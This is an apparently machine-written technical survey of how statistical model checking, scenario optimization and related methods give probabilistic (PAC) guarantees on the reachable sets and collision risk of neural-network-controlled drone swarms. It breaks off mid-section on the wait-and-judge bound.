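# Statistical and conformal guarantees on the reachable sets of neural-controlled swarms

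## Reachable sets of a swarm and what sampling can say about them

Reachability analysis works out which states a system can get into, given where it may start and what may disturb it. Engineers use it to check safety. If no reachable state is a collision, the system cannot collide. The calculation becomes very hard for swarms (groups of drones, vehicles or other robots that move at the same time and react to one another), and harder still when a neural network chooses each member's actions. Engineers therefore often simulate many complete missions and derive a statistical guarantee from the results, for instance that with high confidence at most one mission in a thousand leaves a given set of states. Three families of methods yield such guarantees: statistical model checking, scenario optimization and conformal prediction.

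In one example, 20 drones must cross one another's paths in the same block of air. Six numbers describe each drone, three for its position and three for its velocity. A mission lasts 60 seconds, and each drone chooses a new action every 0.6 seconds, which makes 100 decision steps. The mission fails if the two drones in any of the 190 pairs come within 0.5 m of each other.

### Policy, closed loop and joint state

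A policy is the neural network that turns what a drone senses into its next action. Its training ends before anyone computes a guarantee, and it stays fixed afterward. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates methods that check a single decision from methods that check a whole trajectory. Checking a trajectory is much harder because the policy works in a closed loop, where each action changes the state that the policy receives as its next input. A policy that acts acceptably at every step can still fail over a long run because small errors compound. In a swarm, the loop also includes neighboring drones. For example, one drone swerves, the drone beside it senses this and swerves too, and the disturbance spreads.

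Reachability analysis of a swarm therefore follows the joint state, a single list of every drone's variables. *From Global to Local* (2026) uses this construction for a race between two drones with six variables each, for 12 in total. The joint state of the 20 crossing drones has 120 variables.

In discrete time, one step of the closed loop looks like this, in the form that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give for a single controlled system:

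x(t+1) = x(t) + [F(x(t)) + B·u(x(t)) + w(t)]·δ

Here x(t) is the state, F the motion without control, u the network's output, B a matrix that maps this output to the state variables, w(t) a disturbance such as wind, and δ the step length. For a swarm, x is the joint state and u stacks the outputs of all the drones' policies.

### Reachable sets, tubes and sound methods

The reachable set at time t contains every joint state the swarm can be in at that time, given any permitted start and disturbances. The reachable tube collects these sets for every time up to the end of the mission. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) counts a run as a violation if it is outside the tube at any moment. Collisions should also be checked at every moment, because a swarm that is safe at second 60 may have lost two drones in a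 collision at second 31.

The collision set contains every joint state in this 120-dimensional space in which two agents are within 0.5 m of each other. If the tube and the collision set share no state, no mission can have a collision.

Computing the exact tube is infeasible for most nonlinear systems, so engineers compute a larger set that is easier to describe. A method is sound if it deterministically guarantees that its set contains every reachable state of the model. If that set does not intersect the collision set, the swarm is safe in the model. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the swarm may be unable to reach any state in the overlap.

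### Why enclosing every state becomes hard

The difficulty has several sources, and a swarm makes all of them worse. Exact verification of a neural network is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues note. In the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a swarm has one copy of the network per drone. The state space also grows with each drone. A grid with ten cells along each axis has 10^12 cells for two drones and 10^120 for twenty. Methods that avoid grids enclose the reachable states in simple shapes such as boxes, but a box around a tilted or curved set contains empty corners, which the next step has to treat as reachable. This excess accumulates over the mission. Cutting the starting region into smaller pieces reduces it, but the number of pieces multiplies with every dimension cut.

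Verifying even one drone can be difficult for current tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems. The systems have at most 12 state variables, and the networks have at most a thousand neurons. In one benchmark, a single quadrotor must climb to a given altitude and stay there, over five seconds. CORA proved the property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed almost 58 minutes, after splitting the starting region into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach's result was inconclusive, but it proved the property for a starting region a hundred times narrower in each of six directions. When Akinwande and colleagues recast the same benchmark in discrete time, all four tools that supported it, including CORA, gave inconclusive results.

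*Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) computes sound enclosures of the reachable sets of a platoon of vehicles over five time steps of 0.1 seconds. The vehicles have three state variables each, linear dynamics, and neural network controllers with two hidden layers of 15 neurons each. An existing method that treats the platoon as one joint system took 4 seconds for one vehicle, 75 for two, 563 for three, about an hour for four and more than 11 hours for five. The paper's method solves a smaller problem for each vehicle and took 21 seconds for five, with the same bounds.

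That is a large gain, but it depends on the structure of a platoon, where each vehicle responds only to the one in front. Among crossing drones, any of the 190 pairs may matter, and which ones do changes during the flight. Using a separate box for each drone's possible positions also loses information about where the drones are relative to each other. If two drones could each pass through the same point at second 30, but the policy makes one wait whenever the other is there, their boxes still overlap, so the check is inconclusive however well the policy works.

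### Simulating missions instead

A sampling method bounds the probability that a new mission leaves a stated set or breaks the safety rule, but it doesn't prove that every mission will comply. Engineers first choose a sampling law, the probability distribution from which they draw starts, disturbances and anything else that varies, such as the behavior of other aircraft. For the 20 drones, the law might place each drone uniformly at random within a small box around its launch point and draw gusts from a wind model. Engineers then simulate M missions, each with an independent draw, and compute the bound from the results. They only need to be able to run the network and the physics simulation, not inspect how either works.

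Simulation alone does not provide a guarantee. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling as a search for failures that is popular in industry because it scales, but that cannot give formal guarantees. This is true of a search. If engineers steer the simulator toward trouble, the share of failures they find is not the share to expect in service, and if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong places. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a statistical alternative, whose guarantee covers a chosen fraction of the system's behaviors instead of all of them. Unlike a search, this approach draws every mission from the declared probability distribution and counts every mission, including the uneventful ones.

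The true reachable set depends only on which starts and gusts are possible, whereas the probability of leaving an estimated set also depends on how likely they are. If two teams allow the same gusts but one treats strong gusts as common and the other as rare, they face the same reachable set but could get very different probabilities, each correct under its own assumed distribution.

Each mission counts as one sample. At the decision steps alone, a mission of the 20 drones produces 12,000 state values and 19,000 pairwise distances, but it yields a single verdict. Successive steps depend on one another, as do pairs that share a drone, so 1,000 missions of 100 steps each give 1,000 samples, not 100,000. The simulator also has to measure the distances between drones at times between decision steps. Two drones approaching head-on at a combined 10 m/s close 6 m in one 0.6-second step but spend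 only 0.1 seconds within half a meter of each other, so checking only at the decision steps would miss most such encounters.

### The PAC guarantee and its two probabilities

Write R̂ for the estimated set or tube, and V(R̂) for its violation probability, the chance that a new mission drawn from the sampling law leaves it. Coverage is 1 − V(R̂). Nobody can observe V(R̂) directly. What the M simulated missions support is a bound of this form:

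P( V(R̂) > ε ) ≤ β

This means that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the M missions, the chance that a new mission leaves the set is at most ε. This is called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, where β governs the "probably" and ε the "approximately". *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) shows that conformal prediction, scenario optimization and a simple test on fresh samples can all give bounds of this form.

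| Symbol | Meaning | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| M | number of simulated missions | chosen by the engineers |
| A | number of agents | 20 |
| d | dimensions of the joint state | 120 |
| ε | bound on the violation probability | for instance 0.001 |
| β | confidence failure: the chance of a sample so unrepresentative that the stated ε is wrong | for instance 10^−9 |
| τ | simulator gap: a stated bound on the distance between simulated and real missions, as distributions | 0 if the simulator is perfect |

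The first probability, ε, bounds the chance that the next mission leaves the set. If ε is 0.001 and the operator flies 10,000 missions, up to ten of them on average may leave the set without violating the guarantee. The second, β, bounds the chance of drawing a sample that yields a set for which the stated ε is false. Suppose a policy fails in one mission out of a hundred. A hundred simulated missions will all succeed 37% of the time, and a team that draws such a batch sees no sign of a problem. With a thousand missions, the chance of seeing no failures falls to about 0.004%. Once the team has drawn its sample, the stated ε is either true or false for the resulting set, and flying more missions does not change that. Averaged over both sources of chance, the probability that the next mission leaves the set is at most ε + β, so a β of one in a billion adds practically nothing.

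A guarantee about leaving a tube is also a guarantee about collisions if the tube does not overlap the collision set, because any mission that collides must then have left the tube. If the two overlap, a mission can stay inside the tube and still collide. Engineers can instead apply the same bound directly to the safety rule, counting a mission as a violation if any two agents came within 0.5 m of each other.

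Control engineers used to certainty may object to two layers of probability. In their 2025 paper, Dietrich and colleagues examine whether enlarging the estimated set a little could remove the probabilities. This requires extra knowledge, typically a limit L on how fast the safety margin can change from one point to the next. Their argument uses points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, where the bad points make up a share ε of the volume. The bad points may themselves form a ball, with radius ε^(1/d), so keeping that radius fixed as d grows requires ε to shrink exponentially. With ε = 0.001, the radius is 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.94 in 120 dimensions. In the latter case, the margin at the center of the bad ball can be wrong by 0.94·L.

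Guaranteeing that the margin is nowhere wrong by more than γ requires at least (L/γ)^d sample points, or about 10^36 when γ is half of L and d = 120. Dietrich and colleagues add that anyone who knows L often knows enough to compute a conventional sound enclosure instead. They conclude that removing the probabilities is rarely worthwhile, which is hard to dispute for a swarm of this size.

### One policy, one sampling law, one simulator

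A PAC guarantee applies only to the policy used in the simulated missions. It does not carry over to a retrained policy, even one with better average performance on every measure. If engineers use the M missions to find and fix the policy's mistakes, they cannot reuse those missions as evidence for the repaired policy, because it has been fitted to them. They also need new missions if the sampling law changes, for example to reflect a windier season.

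The guarantee likewise depends on the simulator, and sound methods also depend on a model. One ARCH-COMP benchmark requires a neural network to bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that the controller does so when the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The team behind a fourth tool, immrax, modeled the same network as acting continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the controller then fails. For sampled missions, τ denotes how far the simulator may be from reality, and omitting τ from a guarantee amounts to assuming that it is zero.

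## Statistical model checking: counting failures in simulated missions

Statistical model checking tests each simulated mission against a safety rule, counts the missions that break it, and converts the count into a bound on the violation probability. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's core as Monte Carlo simulation followed by a statistical evaluation. Engineers can also check a reachable tube this way, provided they fix the tube before drawing the missions. If they fit the tube to the same missions, they need the bounds of scenario optimization.

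### From a safety rule to a verdict

Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how a run unfolds. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually". If the 20 crossing drones must never collide and must all reach their destinations, the rule is G(no collision) ∧ F(all arrived).

Software then compiles the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state as the mission proceeds. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) does this for games between learning agents, and one of its automata suits the drone mission. It begins in a waiting state and moves to an accepting state once all drones have arrived. A collision, before or after arrival, moves it to a dead state with no exit. The mission gets a 1 if the automaton ends in the accepting state and a 0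 otherwise. Compilation can take very long in the worst case, but the paper reports that existing tools need only milliseconds for typical rules.

The verdict depends on the mission having a time limit. Without one, a drone that is still circling might yet arrive, and no finite simulation can settle whether it will. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) identifies unlimited horizons as one of two features that make guarantees much harder to obtain. A 60-second mission avoids this problem. The other feature, discussed below, is choices that the model leaves open.

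### Estimating the violation probability

Let p be the true violation probability and k the number of failures in M independent missions. The natural estimate of p is k/M. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off it can be:

P( |k/M − p| ≥ error ) ≤ 2·exp(−2·M·error²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for M gives the number of missions needed:

M ≥ ln(2/β) / (2·error²)

For an error of 0.01 and β = 0.05, the formula gives 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400 missions. It doesn't depend on the number of drones or the size of the network, so a swarm with 120 state variables needs no more missions than a single pendulum, though each mission takes longer to simulate.

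An error of 0.01 is large for a safety claim, and shrinking it to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many missions, or 1.8 million. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including p = 1/2, where the results vary most. It makes no use of the fact that results vary far less when failures are rare.

The exact binomial bound, due to Clopper and Pearson, does. Suppose the true violation probability were some value q. The chance of seeing k failures or fewer would then be a sum of binomial terms, and this sum shrinks as q grows. The bound ε is the value of q at which it has shrunk to β:

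Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(M, i)·ε^i·(1−ε)^(M−i) = β

If p is larger than ε, the team has drawn a sample with unusually few failures, which happens with probability at most β. Statistical software computes ε as the 1 − β quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and M − k.

With no failures, only the term for i = 0 remains, so (1−ε)^M = β. This gives the zero-failure rule:

ε = 1 − β^(1/M) ≈ ln(1/β)/M

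At β = 0.05 the numerator is almost exactly 3, so 3,000 missions without a failure give an ε of about 0.001. Failures loosen the bound, but they don't ruin it:

| Failures | ε after 3,000 missions | Missions needed for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | about 7,750 |

All rows in the table use β = 0.05. For 3,000 missions without a failure, a one-sided Hoeffding bound on the failure probability is 0.022, more than twenty times the table's bound for the same data.

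Reducing the violation probability ε requires many more clean missions than reducing β to raise the confidence. Lowering β from 0.05 to one in a billion raises the number of clean missions needed for ε = 0.001 from 2,995 to about 20,700. Lowering ε to one in a million takes three million clean missions even at β = 0.05, so rare collisions call for other techniques, such as importance splitting.

Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model checkers compute intervals from the central limit theorem, and that these intervals miss the true probability more often than they should. The textbook interval has a half-width proportional to the square root of (k/M)·(1 − k/M). This is zero when there are no failures, so after 3,000 clean missions the interval would put the swarm's failure probability at exactly zero. They recommend using the exact bound instead.

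### Testing against a limit

Often we only need to know whether p is below a limit. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test can then require many fewer simulated missions, because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test has three steps.

1. Choose two probabilities, p_good and p_bad. A swarm with a violation probability of p_bad or more should fail the test, and one with p_good or less should pass. Between them lies the indifference region, where either answer is acceptable. Let β be the tolerated chance of passing a bad swarm, and β′ that of failing a good one.
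2. Start with a ratio Λ = 1 and update it after each mission. A failure multiplies Λ by p_bad/p_good, and a success multiplies it by (1 − p_bad)/(1 − p_good). Λ therefore compares how well the two probabilities explain the results so far.
3. Stop and pass the swarm if Λ falls to β. Stop and fail it if Λ rises to 1/β′. Otherwise simulate another mission.

The limits in step 3 keep both error rates within their bounds. Wald's own stopping limits, β/(1−β′) and (1−β)/β′, end the test slightly sooner but meet those bounds only approximately.

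With p_good = 0.0005 and p_bad = 0.001, each failure doubles Λ and each success lowers it by about 0.05%. If both error rates are set at 0.05, the swarm passes after 5,987 missions without a failure, and each failure adds about 1,385 successes to that requirement. The swarm fails the test if five failures occur in the first 940 missions. If the true failure probability is 0.0005, the test takes roughly 18,000 missions on average, compared with about 31,000 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. If it is 0.0001, the test takes about 7,000. Tests run longest when the true probability lies inside the indifference region, where the error guarantees do not apply.

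A clean run takes 5,987 missions here, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule, because this test can still pass after a few failures. The zero-failure rule is the extreme case of the test, with p_good set to 0. Each success then multiplies Λ by 0.999, which brings it down to 0.05 after 2,995 missions, and the first failure ends the test. A team that expects some failures should plan for the extra missions in advance.

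### Deep statistical model checking

None of this mathematics is specific to neural networks. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) shows how to apply it to them. The method starts with a Markov decision process, a formal model that lists the available actions in every state and the probability of each outcome, but leaves open which action to take. At every step, the simulator passes the current state to the trained network and carries out the action it returns. Because the network settles every choice, the model becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance remains, and a statistical model checker can sample it while treating the network as a black box.

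The benchmark is Racetrack, in which a vehicle on a grid map has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. The network picks an acceleration or deceleration at each step, and with some probability the action has no effect. The paper lists its simplifications: there is only one vehicle, it knows its exact position and speed, and the road and weather never change.

Some networks were highly unsafe on these maps, although the standard measures of learning performance did not reveal it. Heat maps of the results showed which parts of the track were dangerous. On maps of moderate size, Gros and colleagues could also remove the network and compute the best possible policy by exhaustive model checking. This comparison separates crashes that the network causes from crashes that no driver could have avoided. It would be very useful for a swarm, but an exhaustive search over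 20 drones is infeasible. Sampling still works at that size because its memory use does not grow with the number of states.

The main practical obstacle is that someone has to write the formal model, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*. Most swarm simulators are ordinary programs. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues offer a tool that uses Gymnasium, a common programming interface for training environments, instead of a formal model.

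### Uses on several agents

Published checks of multi-agent systems cover simpler systems than their titles suggest. In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\**, Das and Prabhakar (2022) study two robots that move at random, without neural networks, on a grid of up to ten by ten cells. They treat each robot's path as a separate run of the model, so "the robots never share a cell" is a condition on two runs. This is why they need HyperPCTL\*, a temporal logic that can relate several runs to one another. The runs are independent, so neither robot reacts to the other. If drones do react to each other, each simulated mission has to track their joint state, and ordinary temporal logic is then enough.

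Their Bayesian test starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p. It then computes the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit "p is within the limit" than "p is above it", and accepts once the factor reaches 1/β. On a six-by-six grid with eight steps, the test needed 33 samples on average, while a sequential ratio test needed 348 or 4,096, depending on the width of the indifference region.

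Those numbers look far better than anything in the table above, mainly because the limit was 0.5, and eight collision-free runs are enough to show that robots collide less than half the time. The error guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because it is an average over the prior. With a uniform prior and a limit of 0.001, 19 clean missions would bring the Bayes factor to 20, enough for β = 0.05. But a swarm that fails in 1% of missions would fly 19 clean missions 83% of the time. The average error stays within 5% only because a uniform prior gives most of its weight to swarms that fail often, which the test easily detects.

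Das and Prabhakar also report that the sequential ratio test reached no decision within 30 minutes when the robots could not collide. This happened because the variant they compared against puts an indifference region around 0 as well as around the limit. Wald's test does not have this problem, as the run of 5,987 clean missions shows.

In *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation* (Roy, Smolka and colleagues, 2020), each agent steers with its own copy of the same neural network, which receives the positions and velocities of the seven nearest agents, itself included. The network learned from a central controller that sees the whole flock, and it trained only on flocks of seven. The statistical check measured how often and how fast flocks of 7 to 16 settle into a V, but did not cover collisions. A flock counts as settled when a cost function based on clear views, matched velocities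 and aerodynamic benefit falls below a threshold.

The success rate was 95.1% for seven agents, 84.2% for 15 and 73.4% for 16, even though the paper relaxed the threshold and lengthened the runs as flocks grew. A bound computed for one swarm size does not carry over to another. Each figure comes from 396,140 simulated runs, the number the paper's formula gives for an error of 0.01 and a β of 0.0001. That formula is looser than Hoeffding's, which requires about 49,500 runs, an eighth as many.

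Adalat and colleagues come closest to what a swarm needs because they test several learned policies acting together, give each agent a temporal rule, and use new episodes for the final check. They train agents on eight games, freeze the policies and run 1,000 episodes for each of five training runs. Their Hoeffding intervals extend 0.043 to either side, which is sometimes too wide to show whether an agent meets its requirement. In a harvesting game, one agent had to succeed with probability at least 0.8. It succeeded in 81.7% of episodes, but the result is inconclusive because the interval, from 0.774 to 0.860, includes 0.8. When all 1,000 episodes succeeded, the interval's lower limit was 0.957, while the exact binomial bound would have been 0.996.

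Their paper also covers the case where each agent has its own rule. Engineers can evaluate all the rules on the same missions, but they must divide β among the rules for all the bounds to hold simultaneously. With 20 rules at β/20 each, the number of missions that Hoeffding's inequality requires for an error of 0.01 rises from 18,400 to about 33,400.

### Choices that nobody resolved

A policy determines what the drones do, but the model may leave other choices open, such as which of two messages arrives first or which way an intruding aircraft turns. A simulator has to resolve these choices to run a mission. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) notes that many tools silently pick among the options with equal probability. The result then describes a system in which those options are equally likely.

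Choosing the order of messages at random can greatly understate the risk of a collision. Suppose a collision happens only if ten successive messages all arrive in an unlucky order, with two possible orders each time. Random choice produces the collision in one mission out of 1,024, but a radio protocol that always favors the unlucky order produces it in every mission.

D'Argenio and colleagues instead sample many complete ways of settling the choices, store each as a single 32-bit number, and estimate the outcome under each. For a swarm, the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst outcome found, but the method cannot certify safety because the search may have missed something worse. Ashok and colleagues obtain two-sided PAC guarantees, even against an opponent, by learning a model of the system as they sample. Their method works for finite models with a known lower limit on the transition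 probabilities, so it does not cover drones with continuous positions and velocities. For such a swarm, the practical course is to give every open choice an explicit probability in the sampling law and report those probabilities with the result.

### Missions that are not independent

Simulating a wind field in detail takes a lot of computation, so a team might generate 30 of them and fly 100 missions in each. The resulting 3,000 missions are not 3,000 independent samples. Suppose that 5% of wind fields cause a collision every time. There is a 21% chance that none of the 30 fields is of this kind, and the team would then report an ε of 0.001 for a swarm that fails in at least 5% of missions.

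Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, for policies that face a new task each time. A bound on the next run requires a newly drawn task for every run. When new tasks are hard to obtain but runs are easy to repeat, they instead compute an exact binomial bound on the success rate within each sampled task, then bound the share of new tasks in which the policy would fall short of a chosen success rate. This gives a two-level guarantee, such as "in most wind fields, most missions succeed", that makes good use of repeated runs.

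### Fresh missions for every new policy

Missions used to repair a policy cannot count as evidence for it, so validation missions must be drawn independently and after the last change to the policy.

Roy and colleagues show how to retrain the network while keeping the test data separate from the training data. They test the network on 10,000 random starts, take states from the failed runs, have the central controller demonstrate what to do from there, retrain, and test on a new batch of 10,000. Over four rounds, the success rate for seven agents rose from 90.1% to 95.2%. Even new batches can slightly bias this estimate, because their results decide when retraining stops. A later check on 396,140 runs played no part in that decision, so its 95.1% success rate is more reliable.

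Choosing among policies causes a similar problem. Say a team tests 20 candidates on 3,000 missions each and keeps one that had no failures. If all 20 have a true violation probability of 0.001, each has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, and the chance that at least one does is 64%. The team can either retest the chosen policy on fresh missions or test each candidate at β/20 from the start, which takes about 6,000 failure-free missions per candidate instead of 3,000.

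### Looking at the results too often

A team might plan 2,995 missions, see one failure, and extend the test to 4,740, where one failure is allowed. If a second failure occurs, it extends the test to 6,290, and then perhaps to 7,750. Each row of the earlier table is correct on its own, but a swarm with a violation probability of exactly 0.001 has about an 11% chance of passing at one of these four points, more than double the stated 5%. Further extensions raise that chance.

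Budde and colleagues warn against an automated form of the same error, in which a tool recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. Even the exact bound then loses its guarantee, because the stopping time depends on the results. A correction exists, but it becomes very hard to compute with as few as 100 to 1,000 runs.

Several simpler remedies keep the guarantee. The team can fix the number of missions in advance, or use the sequential ratio test, whose limits allow for a check after every mission. It can also use part of β for a rough first estimate, then use that estimate to set the size of a second, final sample. If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the team can give each round a smaller share of β than the last, as D'Argenio and colleagues do for their batches. With β/2 for the first round, β/4 for the second and so on, the total never exceeds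 β. The same schedule works for a team that keeps retraining and revalidating until a policy passes, as long as each round uses fresh missions.

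## Scenario optimization and the holdout test: fitting a set to sampled states

Counting failures gives a bound only for a set that engineers fixed before they drew the missions. Scenario optimization uses the same missions to find the set and to bound its violation probability. Engineers choose a type of shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, and a solver computes the smallest one that contains every sampled state. Because the set is fitted to the sample, the bound has to account for how flexible the shape is.

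### The scenario program

Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, fit an ellipsoid to the states that a system reaches at one chosen time:

minimize −log det A

subject to ‖A·x_i − b‖ ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, M

Here x_i is the state of mission i at that time, and the matrix A and vector b fix the ellipsoid's size, orientation and position. The quantity −log det A grows with the volume. The problem is convex in A and b, so any locally optimal solution is also globally optimal. It stays convex however nonlinear the physics and the neural network are, because they affect the problem only through the sampled states x_i.

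In n dimensions, A has n(n+1)/2 free entries because it is symmetric, and b has n. A drone with six state variables therefore needs 27 parameters. A box, or an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, needs only 2n, which is 12 for the same drone.

Devonport and Arcak tried both kinds of ellipsoid on a powered leg brace that lifts a patient from sitting to standing in 3.5 seconds. The model has six state variables and 12 physical parameters that depend on body weight, which they let vary by 5%. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10^−9, their formula required 1,510 simulations for the general ellipsoid and 1,036 for the axis-aligned one. The 12 uncertain parameters did not increase these numbers. They checked the sets with 46,052 further simulations and found that the sets contained between 99.3% and 99.8% of the states, well above the guaranteed 95%.

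### Support scenarios and the convex guarantee

A support scenario is a mission whose removal changes the fitted set. For example, if the fitted set is the smallest interval that contains the final altitudes of 999 missions, the support scenarios are the missions with the lowest and highest altitudes. A new mission falls outside the interval only if its final altitude is lower or higher than all 999. If the 1,000 missions are in random order, the chance that the last one has the lowest or highest altitude is 2/1,000.

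The same argument works for any convex program. A new mission lies outside the set fitted to the other M exactly when it is a support scenario of the program fitted to all M + 1. *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability* (Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak, 2024) restates the result that a convex program with h parameters has at most h support scenarios. Each of the M + 1 missions is equally likely to be the new one, so the violation probability, averaged over samples, is at most h/(M + 1).

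A PAC guarantee needs more than an average. The exact condition for a convex program is

Σ (from i = 0 to h−1) C(M, i)·ε^i·(1−ε)^(M−i) ≤ β

This is the binomial bound for a fixed set that h − 1 of the M missions violated. Fitting h parameters thus costs as much as seeing h − 1 failures, although every sampled mission is inside the set. A simpler condition, which *From Global to Local* uses, is sufficient but asks for more missions than necessary:

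M ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + h)

Devonport and Arcak use a slightly tighter version, with 1.58 in place of 2.

These guarantees bound the share of missions outside the set, but not how far outside it those missions may be. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) shows that a set can cover nearly all the probability and still miss a distant part of the reachable set.

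### What dimension costs a swarm

An ellipsoid around the 120-variable joint state of the 20 crossing drones has 7,380 parameters. The table gives the number of missions required for ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−9.

| Set | Shape parameters | Missions, simple formula | Missions, exact condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, one drone | 12 | about 6,500 | about 4,500 |
| Ellipsoid, one drone | 27 | about 9,500 | about 7,000 |
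| Box, 20 drones jointly | 240 | about 52,000 | about 34,400 |
| Ellipsoid, 20 drones jointly | 7,380 | about 1.48 million | about 790,000 |
| Any set fixed in advance, no violations | none | not applicable | about 2,060 |

Almost all of the joint ellipsoid's parameters describe how drones move relative to one another. Twenty separate ellipsoids would have 540 parameters. The joint ellipsoid has 6,840 more, which link the drones in pairs, 36 for each of the 190 pairs. The joint box has far fewer parameters because it leaves these links out, but it therefore cannot represent a rule such as "one drone waits while the other crosses".

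Even the ellipsoid may fail to represent that rule. Suppose drone A crosses first in half of the missions and drone B in the other half. An ellipsoid that contains both groups of joint states also contains the points halfway between them, and at some of those points the two drones may be in the same place. The ellipsoid then overlaps the collision set even if no mission comes near a collision. When the passing order varies between missions, the fitted set needs to be nonconvex, possibly in several pieces.

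Fitting a reachable tube takes even more missions. With one joint ellipsoid for each of the 100 decision steps, the tube has 738,000 parameters, and the simple formula requires about 148 million missions. Testing a tube fixed in advance still takes 2,060 missions, because each mission gives one pass-or-fail result.

### Leaving out the worst missions

A single mission with a freak gust can stretch the smallest ellipsoid a long way. Engineers can therefore decide in advance to discard k missions and fit the set to the rest. Dietrich and colleagues state the resulting condition in their 2026 comparison:

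C(k+h−1, k)·Σ (from i = 0 to k+h−1) C(M, i)·ε^i·(1−ε)^(M−i) ≤ β

The sum counts the discarded missions as violations, and the factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose which ones to drop. For the one-drone ellipsoid at ε = 0.01 and β = 10^−9, discarding ten missions raises the exact requirement from about 7,000 missions to about 11,500. A fixed set with ten violations would need about 4,350. Discarding is worth the extra missions when a few extreme ones account for much of the set's volume.

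A softer version lets any trajectory leave the set but penalizes the violation. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, treat a whole trajectory as one sample and fit a set for every time step. Each trajectory i gets a slack ξ_i, the most by which it may exceed the constraint at any time step, and the program minimizes the total size of the sets plus ρ times the sum of the slacks. A large ρ forces the sets to contain every trajectory, while a small one gives tighter sets that leave some out.

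After solving the program, Pantazis and Chong count the trajectories that touch or cross a boundary and use that count to compute upper and lower bounds on the violation probability. If the lower bound is well above the tolerated ε, more missions will not help, and the engineers have to raise ρ or choose another shape. The method still requires a convex program, so it does not solve the problem of the two passing orders.

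### Nonconvex shapes

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) fits sets that can bend and have holes. The method lists every product of the state variables up to a chosen order, such as x, y, x², xy and y², and computes how these products vary together across the sample. It uses the result to build a polynomial, the inverse Christoffel function, whose value is low where samples are plentiful and rises steeply away from them. The estimated set contains all points where the polynomial is no higher than its highest value among the sampled states.

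One test of the method used the Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two state variables that is a standard example in this literature. The fitted set followed the curved cloud of states closely and left out an empty region in the middle. Guaranteeing ε = 0.05 with β = 10^−9 took 156,626 simulations. In a check with 46,052 new samples, only about 0.002% fell outside the set, so the guarantee was very loose.

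The required number of samples comes from statistical learning theory and depends on how many coefficients the polynomial can have. A quadrotor model with six state variables and products up to order four required 2,009,600 simulations. When Devonport and colleagues fitted the set only to horizontal position and altitude, they needed 32,292, and the resulting set was slightly tighter. For the joint state of 20 drones, a polynomial built with the same order would have about 1.4 trillion coefficients and require about 6 × 10^15 missions at ε = 0.01.

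The quadrotor example suggests that it is better to fit the swarm's set only to the quantities that the safety rule uses. If each mission reports just the smallest distance between any two drones, the program has one parameter, the lower limit of that distance. After 2,062 missions, engineers can say with β = 10^−9 that at most 1% of new missions will bring two drones closer than the closest approach in the sample. This avoids fitting 7,380 parameters, but the result no longer shows where the swarm goes.

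### Wait and judge

A bound computed in advance has to assume the largest possible number of support scenarios. The alternative is to solve the program, count the support scenarios that actually occurred, and compute ε afterward. This approach is called wait-and-judge. Dietrich and colleagues apply it to nonconvex sets in their 2024 paper. With s support scenarios, the bound is

ε(s) = 1 − [ β / (M·C(M, s)) ]^(1/(M−s))

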